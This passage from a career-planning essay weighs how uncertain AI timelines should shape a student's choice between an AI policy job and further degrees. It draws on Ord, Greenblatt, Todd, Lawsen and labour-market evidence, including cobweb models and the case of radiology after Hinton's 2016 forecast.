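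She might also do some good by changing when transformative AI arrives. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes "state risks", which accumulate for as long as humanity is vulnerable to something like an asteroid, from "step risks", which spike around a single event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. Delaying that event gives people longer to make it safe, but leaves them exposed to the other risks in the meantime. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. The other existential risks in Ord's table total about 7% per century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. On those figures, a delay would do far more good than harm, unless the years just before superintelligence are much more dangerous than average, as MacAskill and Taylor suspect.

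### Different advice for researchers and funders

If the future is worth 30–50% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, someone trying to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk by at least that much more. For example, a researcher who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

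MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once plausibly meet this condition. If transformative AI arrived soon, skilled people would be scarcer than money because new recruits would not be ready. This shortage is also why funders should plan for arrival nearer to 2035. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but with more time they could build up new organisations and research programmes. If progress is slower near the end, they might also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

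Waiting would also give the field time to grow. In the footnotes to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor estimate growth of 10–25% a year from the effective altruism movement's past size and funding. At that rate, resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But resources can also disappear. According to the same footnotes, $16.5 billion of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021 came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. A larger field would also have less left to do if governments had started to take the problem seriously.

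For people who want to improve the future after an AI takeover has been avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for transformative AI to arrive later, for example in 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so this work is less likely to be wasted, though today's systems learn from human writing and may be easier to align than the systems that replace them. MacAskill and Taylor are less sure how much people doing this work could achieve by then. These people would understand the problems better, but many now have friends and colleagues at the leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government or Chinese project.

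2027 is still not a good target for the student. If her job starts next month, she will have about 14 months before the end of that year, and may spend most of them learning the work. She may have very little leverage in a scenario where an experienced researcher would have a great deal.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

MacAskill and Taylor set aside how likely each date is. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be confident about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

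His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median estimate for when all remote work will be automated. Someone who is sure of a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree, some of whom know things she doesn't, are almost certainly wrong.

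Ord's second reason is that many of these people are very unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

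Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ord offers the ability to take over the world, mass permanent unemployment and a doubling of technological progress as examples of the same threshold, but a LessWrong reader pointed out in the comments on *Broad Timelines* that these could arrive years apart. Definitions can't explain the whole range, though, since Kokotajlo's forecast for one fairly specific milestone still covers more than 20 years.

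Ord also thinks people underestimate how different the world will be if transformative AI arrives late. By 2035, the US will have had two more presidential elections, and a financial crash may have put today's leading AI companies out of business. China may have built its own chip industry in response to US export controls, or invaded Taiwan, where the West gets many of its chips. Unemployment may have made AI a central political issue. People who warned about AI in the 2020s may have lost credibility because nothing dramatic had happened.

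This affects what someone should do now. Ord recommends being more open to plans that wouldn't work in today's politics and less willing to compromise one's values to please the people who currently run companies and governments. He also suggests spending less time on daily AI news. In the policy job, the student might learn how to write rules for any developer of powerful AI instead of becoming an expert on one company that may not exist in 2035.

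Ord thinks governments and most of the public should do more to prepare for an early arrival, even more than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready then. But he suspects that AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. They may therefore underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, writing a book or rising through a government department. He guesses that when a project that takes five to ten years to produce results would otherwise be someone's best option, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

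Ord's examples are encouraging but selective. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Both projects grew for years before they had most of their effect. But Ord doesn't discuss slow projects that failed, and these two began when far fewer people expected transformative AI within a decade. He also accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

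Ord had not moved far by July. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, although opinion among experts had swung back towards earlier dates, as Wiblin (2026) describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

### The reply that early scenarios matter more

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should plan with a wide range of dates in mind. But in a comment under the essay, he argued that most people should still focus on early ones.

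Greenblatt thinks early scenarios offer more leverage, partly because they are more neglected. He also thinks it is easier to design useful work for a world that has changed less, and that people may think more clearly about problems that feel close and concrete. His last reason is that early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove. He concedes that this depends on his views about how high the risk is and which kinds of work reduce it. By MacAskill and Taylor's calculation, however, removing a given amount of risk is worth less if the future that follows is likely to go badly in other ways.

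He also considers early arrival more likely than Ord does. In March 2026, he put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years. These are different milestones, since AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms the rest of the world, but the gap between the estimates is still large enough to change a plan. If the student raised the early probability in the invented example from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the later one from 0.5 to 0.4, the early scenario would score higher, 0.75 to 0.56.

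Greenblatt's third argument is that work for early scenarios usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work for late scenarios is less useful if it arrives early. This could make the early plan better even with the original probabilities. Suppose early-focused work does 70% as much good in the later scenario as late-focused work, and late-focused work does only 20% as much good in the early scenario as early-focused work. The early plan is then worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79, and the later plan 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76. The invented example favoured the later date by more than two to one because each plan was worth nothing if the other scenario happened.

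How well work transfers depends on the kind of work. MacAskill and Taylor agree that research for an early arrival builds a community that can move on to other problems. A method for checking what an AI company is doing might also outlast the company. But a campaign built around the claim that AI will transform the world by 2028 could leave its supporters discredited in 2035, as Ord fears.

Greenblatt says that early-focused work generally causes little harm if AI arrives late. One reader of *Broad Timelines* disagreed, because Anthropic and other companies seem to reason that powerful AI is coming soon and that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and they then advance the frontier. Another reader replied that AI companies would race whatever reasons they gave. Even if so, the argument for being at the frontier could still persuade someone who is deciding whether to work for one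 of these companies.

The main exception Greenblatt recognises is work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover. More people should plan for later dates if a large share of effort should go to this work and the same effort achieves more when AI arrives late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain about both. The student could therefore agree with him about research on controlling AI systems and still plan for a later date if her policy job is mainly about who should govern those systems.

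## Whether to train first or start work now

The student's effect on any of these scenarios also depends on how much she can do by the time it happens. Two years of study might make her better at policy work, but other people will be making decisions about AI while she is in class. She can compare the options by dividing the future into periods and adding up what she would achieve in each:

value of a plan = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

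Here w is the weight of a period, meaning how much a given amount of work would matter then. The variable a is how much work she could do in that period, with better work counting as more. Training usually lowers a at first and raises it later.

### A master's degree in public policy

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post on Coefficient Giving's blog, works through a deliberately simple example. Someone can start an entry-level policy job now or study for a master's from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more productive each year from 2029 through 2036, after which the rest of her résumé would matter more.

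If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033 and make later work irrelevant, she would have seven years of work without the degree, or five with it, each worth 1.4 years without it, for the same total of seven. When tlevin replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

But the arrival of transformative AI may not be a deadline. People may make some of the most important decisions shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and others much later, when they choose what to do with it. So tlevin proposes a "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage" (DIAL) distribution, which weights each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it, then adjusts for leverage.

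| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt endorsed roughly these percentages for decision importance. They are weighted toward later dates than his forecasts for the automation of AI research.

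With the unadjusted weights, starting work now is worth 1. If the student takes the degree, she loses the 15% before 2029, does 40% more from 2029 to 2036, and does equally well afterwards, so the degree is worth 0.45 × 1.4 + 0.40 = 1.03. tlevin considers this a more decisive win for the degree, though the margin is only 3%. With the adjusted weights, the degree is worth 0.43 × 1.4 + 0.13 = 0.73, so she should take the job.

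The degree would have to multiply her output by more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8, to make up for the lost years, even if its benefit lasted for the rest of her career. If the benefit ended in 2036, the degree would have to double her output. With the unadjusted weights, these figures fall to about 1.2 and 1.3.

The leverage figures come from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits that they may be totally wrong. However, the job would still be the better option with a much smaller adjustment, as long as leverage before 2029 were more than 1.2 times as high as in the following eight years.

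A more doubtful assumption is that a new employee is fully productive from her first day. If the student would do only half as much in 2027 and 2028 as in later years, starting now would be worth 0.22 + 0.56 = 0.78, not much more than the degree's 0.73. But the job would also teach her something, so the degree is less likely to give her a 40% advantage for eight years.

### How much training has to add

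The table uses the same method to show how much other kinds of training would have to raise the student's later output to be worth doing. It assumes that she starts in January 2027, does no useful work while training, and keeps the benefit for the rest of her career. Within each period, every year has the same weight. The last column is for a 30-year career in which transformative AI never arrives and all years matter equally.

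| Training | Adjusted weights | Unadjusted weights | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of retraining | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| One-year master's | 28% | 8% | 3% |
| Two-year master's | 77% | 18% | 7% |
| Three-year law degree | 98% | 27% | 11% |
| Six-year doctorate | 210% | 67% | 25% |

Short courses are a reasonable choice in every column. A one-year master's that permanently made her 40% more productive would be worth taking even with the adjusted weights, but a two-year master's with the same benefit would not. The choice of weights matters far more for the doctorate. To be worth taking, it would have to make her three times as productive with the adjusted weights, but only a quarter more productive if the forecast failed.

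### A book that may come out too late

Ord's calculation for a slow project is more encouraging. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so a book that would be useless afterwards keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. If the book looked at least 25% better than his best quick project before this discount, it would still be the better choice.

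Toby Ord worried that AGI might arrive too soon for *The Precipice* to be worth writing. There turned out to be time, and many people working on existential risks have told him that the book inspired them. He later thought there was no time for another book, but he now finds that argument weaker than he did then.

Ord loses only 20% because he counts the chance that the book comes too late but leaves out the higher leverage of work done now. If direct work today were worth twice as much as the same work in five years, the book would have to look 2.5 times as good as the quick project, not 1.25 times.

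The comparison with a book is also imperfect for the student. A book does nearly all its good after publication, so Ord asks whether it will be finished in time. Someone deciding whether to study also has to count the work she could have done in a job during those years, which she would give up even if she were certain to graduate before transformative AI arrived.

### Why students and professionals should aim at different dates

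Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained how a person's age might affect the choice in a May 2026 interview, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*. He plans around three scenarios:

- People at the leading AI companies are right, and AI can do the work of an AI researcher within a couple of years. AGI might follow between 2028 and 2030.
- Shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
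- Current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

Some people, like Greenblatt, would focus on the first scenario because early work may have more leverage. Todd replies that a student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a later scenario could be the better bet for the student even if she risks being too late.

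Todd combines the two arguments by picturing a person's ability as a rising curve and the leverage of AI work as a falling one, and he says the best year to aim for is where they cross. Ability and leverage have no common unit, so the crossing point can't be taken literally. The product of the two matters instead, and it peaks when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls.

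Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year, while a student's ability grows by 50% a year for four years and by 10% a year after that. The value of a year of her work rises by 20% annually (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) for four years, to about twice what it is today, and then falls by 12% annually. If every scenario is equally likely, she should aim for one about four years away. A professional whose ability grows by only 10% a year would do the most good now. If some scenarios are likelier than others, each of them would also have to multiply the value of a year's work by the probability of the scenario.

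This is a good reason for the student to plan for a later date than her future boss does, but not necessarily a reason to stay at university. Todd's senior official became influential by working for ten years. The student should compare where the job and the doctorate would each leave her in 2032, not herself with someone who already has power.

The earlier AGI primer from 80,000 Hours gives similar advice by age. People under 24 should typically concentrate on career capital, those over 30 on using the skills they have, and people in between could do either. It also suggests that spending a year becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, because opportunities to help may last for 4 to 15 years. Whether it is depends on how long they last. If every year is equally important and the opportunities last four years, a year of training followed by three years of work at the higher rate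 produces the equivalent of 3.9 years of work, slightly less than the four years possible without training. If they last 15 years, training first produces the equivalent of 18.2 years of work instead of 15.

### If most of the impact comes in a few short windows

Todd's curves are smooth, but some people in AI policy expect most of a person's impact to come in a few short bursts. Someone in an ordinary career might do about the same amount of good every year for 30 years, so a few years of study would reduce her total impact only slightly. But if AI systems become able to do all AI research themselves within about four years, a few moments when politicians urgently want advice might matter more than the rest of her career. Nobody can reliably predict those moments, so she would want to be near the people making decisions and free to drop other work. On this view, a six-year doctorate is very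 hard to defend.

Supporters of this view compare the situation to March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID-19. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the epidemiologists with the best credentials.

The comparison is a good argument for being available in a crisis, but it doesn't show that the student should skip training. The people who wrote the pandemic plans needed years to do it. A doctoral student who controls her own time might also find it easier to help in an emergency than a junior civil servant who needs her manager's permission.

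Short windows don't favour early work by themselves either. If a window worth ten ordinary years has a one-in-ten chance of opening each year, being ready for it for a year is worth one ordinary year on average. The case against the doctorate depends on the windows coming soon. If 80% of what the student could ever achieve fell before 2033, a doctorate that kept her away from policy until then would have to make her five times as productive afterwards to break even.

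She might also doubt that she could be useful so quickly. Defenders of an early start reply that many questions in AI policy are too new for anyone to have more than a couple of years' head start. On some of them, a person can read almost everything in a few months, and several newcomers have become leading experts on a narrow subject within a year. Those examples are encouraging, but the student can't tell how likely she is to succeed without knowing how many people tried and failed.

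Todd's senior official and the successful newcomer also have different kinds of influence. A newcomer who knows more than anyone else about how to inspect data centres, for example, can write the proposal a minister needs, but probably can't get it through a hostile department. That might take someone with ten years of contacts. If the student joins the policy office, she could become an expert on one such question in her first year and build contacts more slowly.

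### Doctorates

Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, makes the best case for not ruling out a doctorate, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed by the site's definition. If AGI hadn't yet arrived and would make all later work useless, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so a doctorate would be worth the delay if it made someone a little over twice as productive.

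Lawsen didn't think anyone should take those forecasts literally. His more important point was that a doctorate, after a year or two of classes in some countries, is more like an entry-level research job than a delay. His examples of useful work by students were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate. If the student could do half as much good during her doctorate as in the job, the required increase in her later output would fall from 210% to about 105% with the adjusted weights, and from 67% to 33% with the unadjusted ones.

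Lawsen concludes that the right supervisor, topic and temperament matter more than when AGI arrives. One reader objected that if timelines are short, people should at least need a stronger personal fit to justify doing a doctorate. Another thought Lawsen had understated the urgency. If the AI safety community is still growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrives, building it a year sooner is worth 10–20% more, and a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade from now. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't achieve as much as ten people working for ten years.

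Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include this effect, but thought other factors he had left out favored training first. People working just before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like, and experienced researchers may become more useful as the field fills with beginners who need supervision. A person who enters a field with a doctorate also tends to miss the most junior years of work rather than the best ones.

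A former student in Germany who left a doctorate in AI safety makes the opposite case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. Academics often lack the computing power and access needed to study the most advanced models. They are also far from the companies that might use their results, and may spend years on a problem that nobody there needs to solve. Students can wait months to learn whether a project has worked, and many become unhappy. Machine-learning employers tend to care more about good work than degrees, and the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. (Interpretability is research into how AI systems work internally.)

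Most of these objections apply to technical research, and some are weaker for the student's choice. A thesis on AI policy needs little computing power, and the same essay accepts that a doctorate can give people more credibility in governance. It also lists learning to judge research ideas as a good reason to do a doctorate. A reader added that enrolling is the easiest way for someone without a doctorate to get paid to do research.

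If transformative AI is delayed for decades, she would have the most time to benefit from a doctorate. It could qualify her for a professorship, which she could not get after a few years in a policy office. But she could also start the doctorate later. According to *Should you do a PhD*, people can generally wait as long as they want before starting, but those who drop out may find it hard to get a second chance. Lawsen notes that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to get into one.

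These points favour taking the job first, provided she could get a similar place later. If progress is slow, she will still have time to study, but if it is fast, she can't get back the years she spent in class. An exceptional supervisor who won't be taking students in 2029 could change this conclusion. If she chooses the doctorate, she should decide before enrolling when she will reconsider, as the former student did.

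### Professional degrees

The two-year master's is a safer choice than a research project designed for a late arrival of advanced AI. tlevin notes that the degree will still be useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029, while the research may be about a form of AI development that never happens. Even so, tlevin has taken four years' leave from a master's and probably won't go back.

The calculation is different if a profession legally requires a degree. Someone who wants to practise law can't start the same job three years sooner by skipping the degree, so she has to compare law with a different career. In a dispute over AI regulation, a lawyer might do far more than twice as much good as someone without legal training, enough to pass the test in the table. Someone who wants a law degree only to look more credible in a policy job probably wouldn't gain that much.

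She should also ask what the qualification will be worth if AI learns to do part of the work. Todd points out that radiologists in the US earn around $500,000 a year and that their numbers have risen, although AI is good at reading scans. They spend only about a third of their time on images, and automating that work makes them more productive. Cash machines had a similar effect on bank clerks. Each branch needed half as many staff, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of clerks rose for 20 years before smartphone banking reduced it.

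Todd therefore recommends skills that are hard to automate completely, such as dealing with people and making judgements in messy situations. He doesn't think a college student who could become a consultant should retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is large and might take a long time to disappear. But he thinks the case for a trade has become stronger for someone who was already undecided between a trade and college.

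### Early jobs and mid-career moves

80,000 Hours argues in its primer that working at a relevant organisation is often the best way for a beginner to gain skills and contacts, as well as the best way to help soon. If a beginner can't find such a job, it suggests that two years of excelling at something else are probably better than four years of mediocre work on AI, because they will open up better opportunities.

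If the forecast is wrong, her experience in AI policy will probably still be useful, since governments will have to deal with AI even if it never transforms the world. Skipping the doctorate might still hurt her in other ways. An independent researcher who had skipped one, partly because of the low pay, told Lawsen that this had made it harder to learn rigorous methods and gain credibility. The researcher still thought the decision was worth it, because it left more time to learn the skills that AI safety needs.

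Mid-career people usually have less to gain from another degree. The primer suggests they spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. If nobody hires them, they should ask what would make them better candidates within 3 to 12 months. Todd says organisations working on AI risk are short of managers, accountants and people who can hire staff. An experienced accountant could fill one of those jobs without becoming an expert on AI, so her ability to contribute might rise sharply after only a few months.

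Todd gives Jess Whittlestone as an example of a less direct route. She studied philosophy at Oxford, then worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team. She later moved into AI ethics and then led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Her earlier job gave her policy experience that would have been useful whether or not AI became important.

If the forecast fails, someone who moved mid-career loses more than the six months of retraining in the table. The primer says that people who work on AI for five years can probably return to their previous path. That may be true of a software engineer, but a surgeon would be out of practice, and a civil servant might lose seniority and part of a pension. Either could start by taking unpaid leave or advising an AI policy group part time, and resign only if the work suited them.

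The benefits of starting early can also take years to appear. In 2015 or 2016, when 80,000 Hours encouraged people to consider working on AI, Todd chose to keep building the effective altruism community because it suited his skills and AI's future was still very uncertain. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice. People who did are often in senior positions at nonprofits, research teams and governments. They started while AGI still seemed far away to most people, and had about ten years to build their careers before the decisions they had prepared for became urgent.

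## What happens when many people train for the same forecast

Few people were moving into AI risk work around 2015. The student is reading much the same advice in 2026, but so are many other people. If one in a hundred of 80,000 Hours' 500,000 newsletter subscribers trained for this work, 5,000 people would be looking for jobs, perhaps in the same year as her, in a field that employs only a few thousand.

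### The cobweb model

Economists have studied this problem most closely in engineering, where a degree takes about four years. Richard Freeman argued in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) that students who respond to current salaries can turn a shortage into a glut. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example. Employers suddenly wanted more engineers, but training them took years, so salaries jumped and more students chose engineering. When those students graduated four years later, salaries fell, and enrolment fell too, which led to the next shortage.

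In an invented example, employers want 200 − w thousand engineers when the salary is w thousand dollars, and that salary leads to a workforce of 50 + 0.5w thousand engineers four years later. At $100,000, employers want 100,000 engineers and the workforce is also 100,000, so nothing changes. Then a space programme raises demand to 230 − w thousand.

| Year | Engineers | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 100,000 | $100,000 |
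| 0 | 100,000 | $130,000 |
| 4 | 115,000 | $115,000 |
| 8 | 107,500 | $122,500 |
| 12 | 111,250 | $118,750 |

The market eventually settles at 110,000 engineers and $120,000. Someone who enrols in year 0 sees a salary of $130,000 and graduates to one of $115,000. Someone who enrols in year 4, when everyone is complaining of a glut, does better. The swings shrink by half each time because supply responds to salaries half as strongly as demand does. If supply responded more strongly than demand, they would grow. (The example also lets the entire workforce adjust every four years. Real swings would be slower, since most engineers stay where they are.)

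The model fails if students look ahead. If they could work out that salaries would settle at $120,000, just enough of them would enrol in year 0 and there would be no glut. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model with forward-looking students fits the American data reasonably well. In earlier work summarised by the National Academies, they compared students who consider only current wages with students who also consider past or future wages, and concluded that students appear to look ahead. The model also fails if employers can find workers without waiting for students to graduate. Since the US expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers have been able to recruit engineers from abroad within a year.

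The dispute isn't settled, though. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988) extended Freeman's model, originally fitted to 1948–1972, and found that it tracked enrolment up to 1986. For schoolteachers, *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that the two models fit the past almost equally well but behave very differently in simulations. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* showed that cycles can arise even when workers predict wages correctly and can change occupation freely, so a boom followed by a bust doesn't prove that students were short-sighted.

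Longer training leaves more time for conditions to change. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government greatly expanded the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which raised wages for biomedical scientists. Someone who started a six-year doctorate in 2001 because of those wages would have graduated four years after the expansion ended.

A forecast can take the place of the salary in Freeman's model. Suppose advisers correctly say that a field will need 100 more people in 2032, and 10,000 people read this. If 1% of them train for it, the field gets the people it needs. If 3% do, 200 of them will have trained for jobs that don't exist. If all the readers expect a rush and stay away, the shortage remains. A mistaken forecast that a profession will disappear can also create a shortage if students believe it.

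### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though The New Republic reports that he added it might take ten.

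The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. He now distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy software, who pays for a scan and who is liable for a mistake.

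The prediction had some early support. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one finding in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's work. According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of the same essay, models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI.

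Reading scans is also only about a third of the job, as Todd pointed out. The rest includes supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. There are legal obstacles as well. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

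Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. This is a reasonable account of his prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice, which was about radiologists as a whole.

### What medical students said

Several surveys have asked medical students whether AI puts them off radiology. Gong, Nugent and colleagues (2019) invited students at all 17 Canadian medical schools for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) received answers from students at 19 of the 34 British schools for *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*. The other figures in the table come from Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth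 of medical students from pursuing radiology*, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* and Seng, Breit and colleagues (2025), in *Counting coins in the dark*.

| Place | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2018 | 322 | A sixth of those who would otherwise have put radiology first would not consider it because of anxiety about AI |
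| UK | 484 | 49% agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology, and 27% disagreed |
| US | 463 | 21.4% put radiology first if they ignored AI, and 17.7% if they took it into account |
| São Paulo | 101 | Of 26 who had considered radiology, 11 dropped it because of AI |
| Thailand, 2024 | 352 | 29% agreed that AI made them less likely to consider radiology, and 44% disagreed |
| Germany, Switzerland and Austria, 2024 | 1,184 | 33% named AI as a reason to avoid radiology |

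The British result is the least informative about careers, though it looks the most dramatic. A student whose chance of becoming a radiologist fell from 2% to 1% could truthfully agree with the statement. In the American survey, students gave their first choices with and without AI, and the difference was about 17 students. In Canada, the one-sixth who dropped out were roughly a dozen students.

In the German-language survey, Seng and colleagues report that AI discouraged 396 students from radiology, but the question was about what influences "medical students" in general, so some respondents may have been guessing about their classmates. Far more respondents, 62%, named the lack of patient contact. Only 1.7% of the students at the universities replied.

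In the British survey, the 45 students who had been taught something about AI were more open to radiology than the rest. The teaching may have reassured them, or students who already liked radiology may have sought out the teaching. The worry hasn't gone away. According to the vendor RT Medical, a recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents found that AI discouraged 33% of those drawn to radiology and encouraged 13%.

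None of these surveys followed the students to see what they chose. For that, one has to look at applications.

### What happened to radiology

US hospitals offered 1,239 training places in diagnostic radiology in the 2026 match, the national system that assigns new doctors to hospitals, and filled 98% of them, according to NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). The count excludes 29 places reserved for doctors with earlier training. Hospitals offered 1,208 places in 2025, a record at the time. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) includes interventional radiology and gives a total of 1,478 places, 5% more than the year before.

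The number of practising radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay in 2025 was $571,000 by one estimate, up 9% in a year. Another estimate was $520,000, up 48% from 2015 before adjusting for inflation. In May 2026, a recruiting site counted 7,469 open jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. A student who ignored Hinton in 2016 and trained in radiology would probably be glad now.

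It is doubtful that Hinton's forecast caused the shortage, although Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* says it did. In the paper's own figures, the share of final-year American medical students applying to radiology had already fallen from 5–7% to 3.8% by 2015, the year before he spoke.

The numbers after 2016 are more consistent with his having had an influence, but only for a while. APDR's *Matching Plan Committee Notification*, from an association of radiology training directors, implies about 18 applicants for every 10 places in 2018, 16 in 2020 and 20 in 2023. Applications have since fallen again, by 15.5% from their peak, while the number of places has risen. The association doesn't give a cause, and the number of applicants for medical training overall also fell in the latest year.

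More importantly, few places went unfilled. In 2020, the worst year, hospitals failed to fill 35 of 1,146 places in the match, and between 2018 and 2021 they failed to fill 80 of about 4,500, or under 2%. The forecast may have changed who became a radiologist, but it can't have reduced the number by much, because the number of places set the limit. In 1997 Congress froze the number of training posts that Medicare pays for, and it didn't expand that number meaningfully until 2021. A cobweb requires supply to respond to students' choices, which it mostly can't do in American medicine.

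Demand also grew faster than anyone who listened to Hinton would have planned for. Marit Health cites a study of 167 practices in which scans rose by 31% between early 2018 and early 2024. Each radiologist read about 49 scans a day at both dates, so the practices must have used roughly 30% more radiologist time. By early 2024, AI had not made the average radiologist measurably faster.

Gans thinks that if radiologists are thriving in a job so obviously exposed to AI, other jobs are probably safer than people feared. That goes too far, because in most jobs, including junior programming, no law requires a licensed human to finish the work.

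### Warnings of a shortage of scientists

In the late 1980s, the US National Science Foundation forecast a shortage of scientists and engineers. A student who reads a forecast like that should ask whether it compares the number of graduates with the number of jobs, or only with earlier numbers of graduates. Suppose 200,000 people earned science degrees in one year and only 180,000 are expected to earn them ten years later. If there are jobs for 150,000, there will still be a surplus. Better pay could also bring the number of graduates back up, as it does in Freeman's model.

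Wages are another check. Kuehn and Salzman explain that employers can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, so a shortage may raise wages considerably in the short term. But economists who looked for a classic shortage of engineers in the 1950s and 1960s found little evidence of one in data on wages, employment and graduates.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Radiology is a protected profession, so evidence from less protected ones may be a better guide to what AI does to beginners. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, though Amodei has more recently argued that it may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Companies including Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of employees. These announcements are weak evidence of AI's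 effect on jobs, because a company that had hired too many people might also prefer to blame AI.

A better test would compare beginners in exposed occupations with older workers in the same occupations and with beginners in other occupations. Even then, something other than AI, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, could have affected the same beginners at the same time. A study of people who already have jobs could miss the effect entirely if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing workers.

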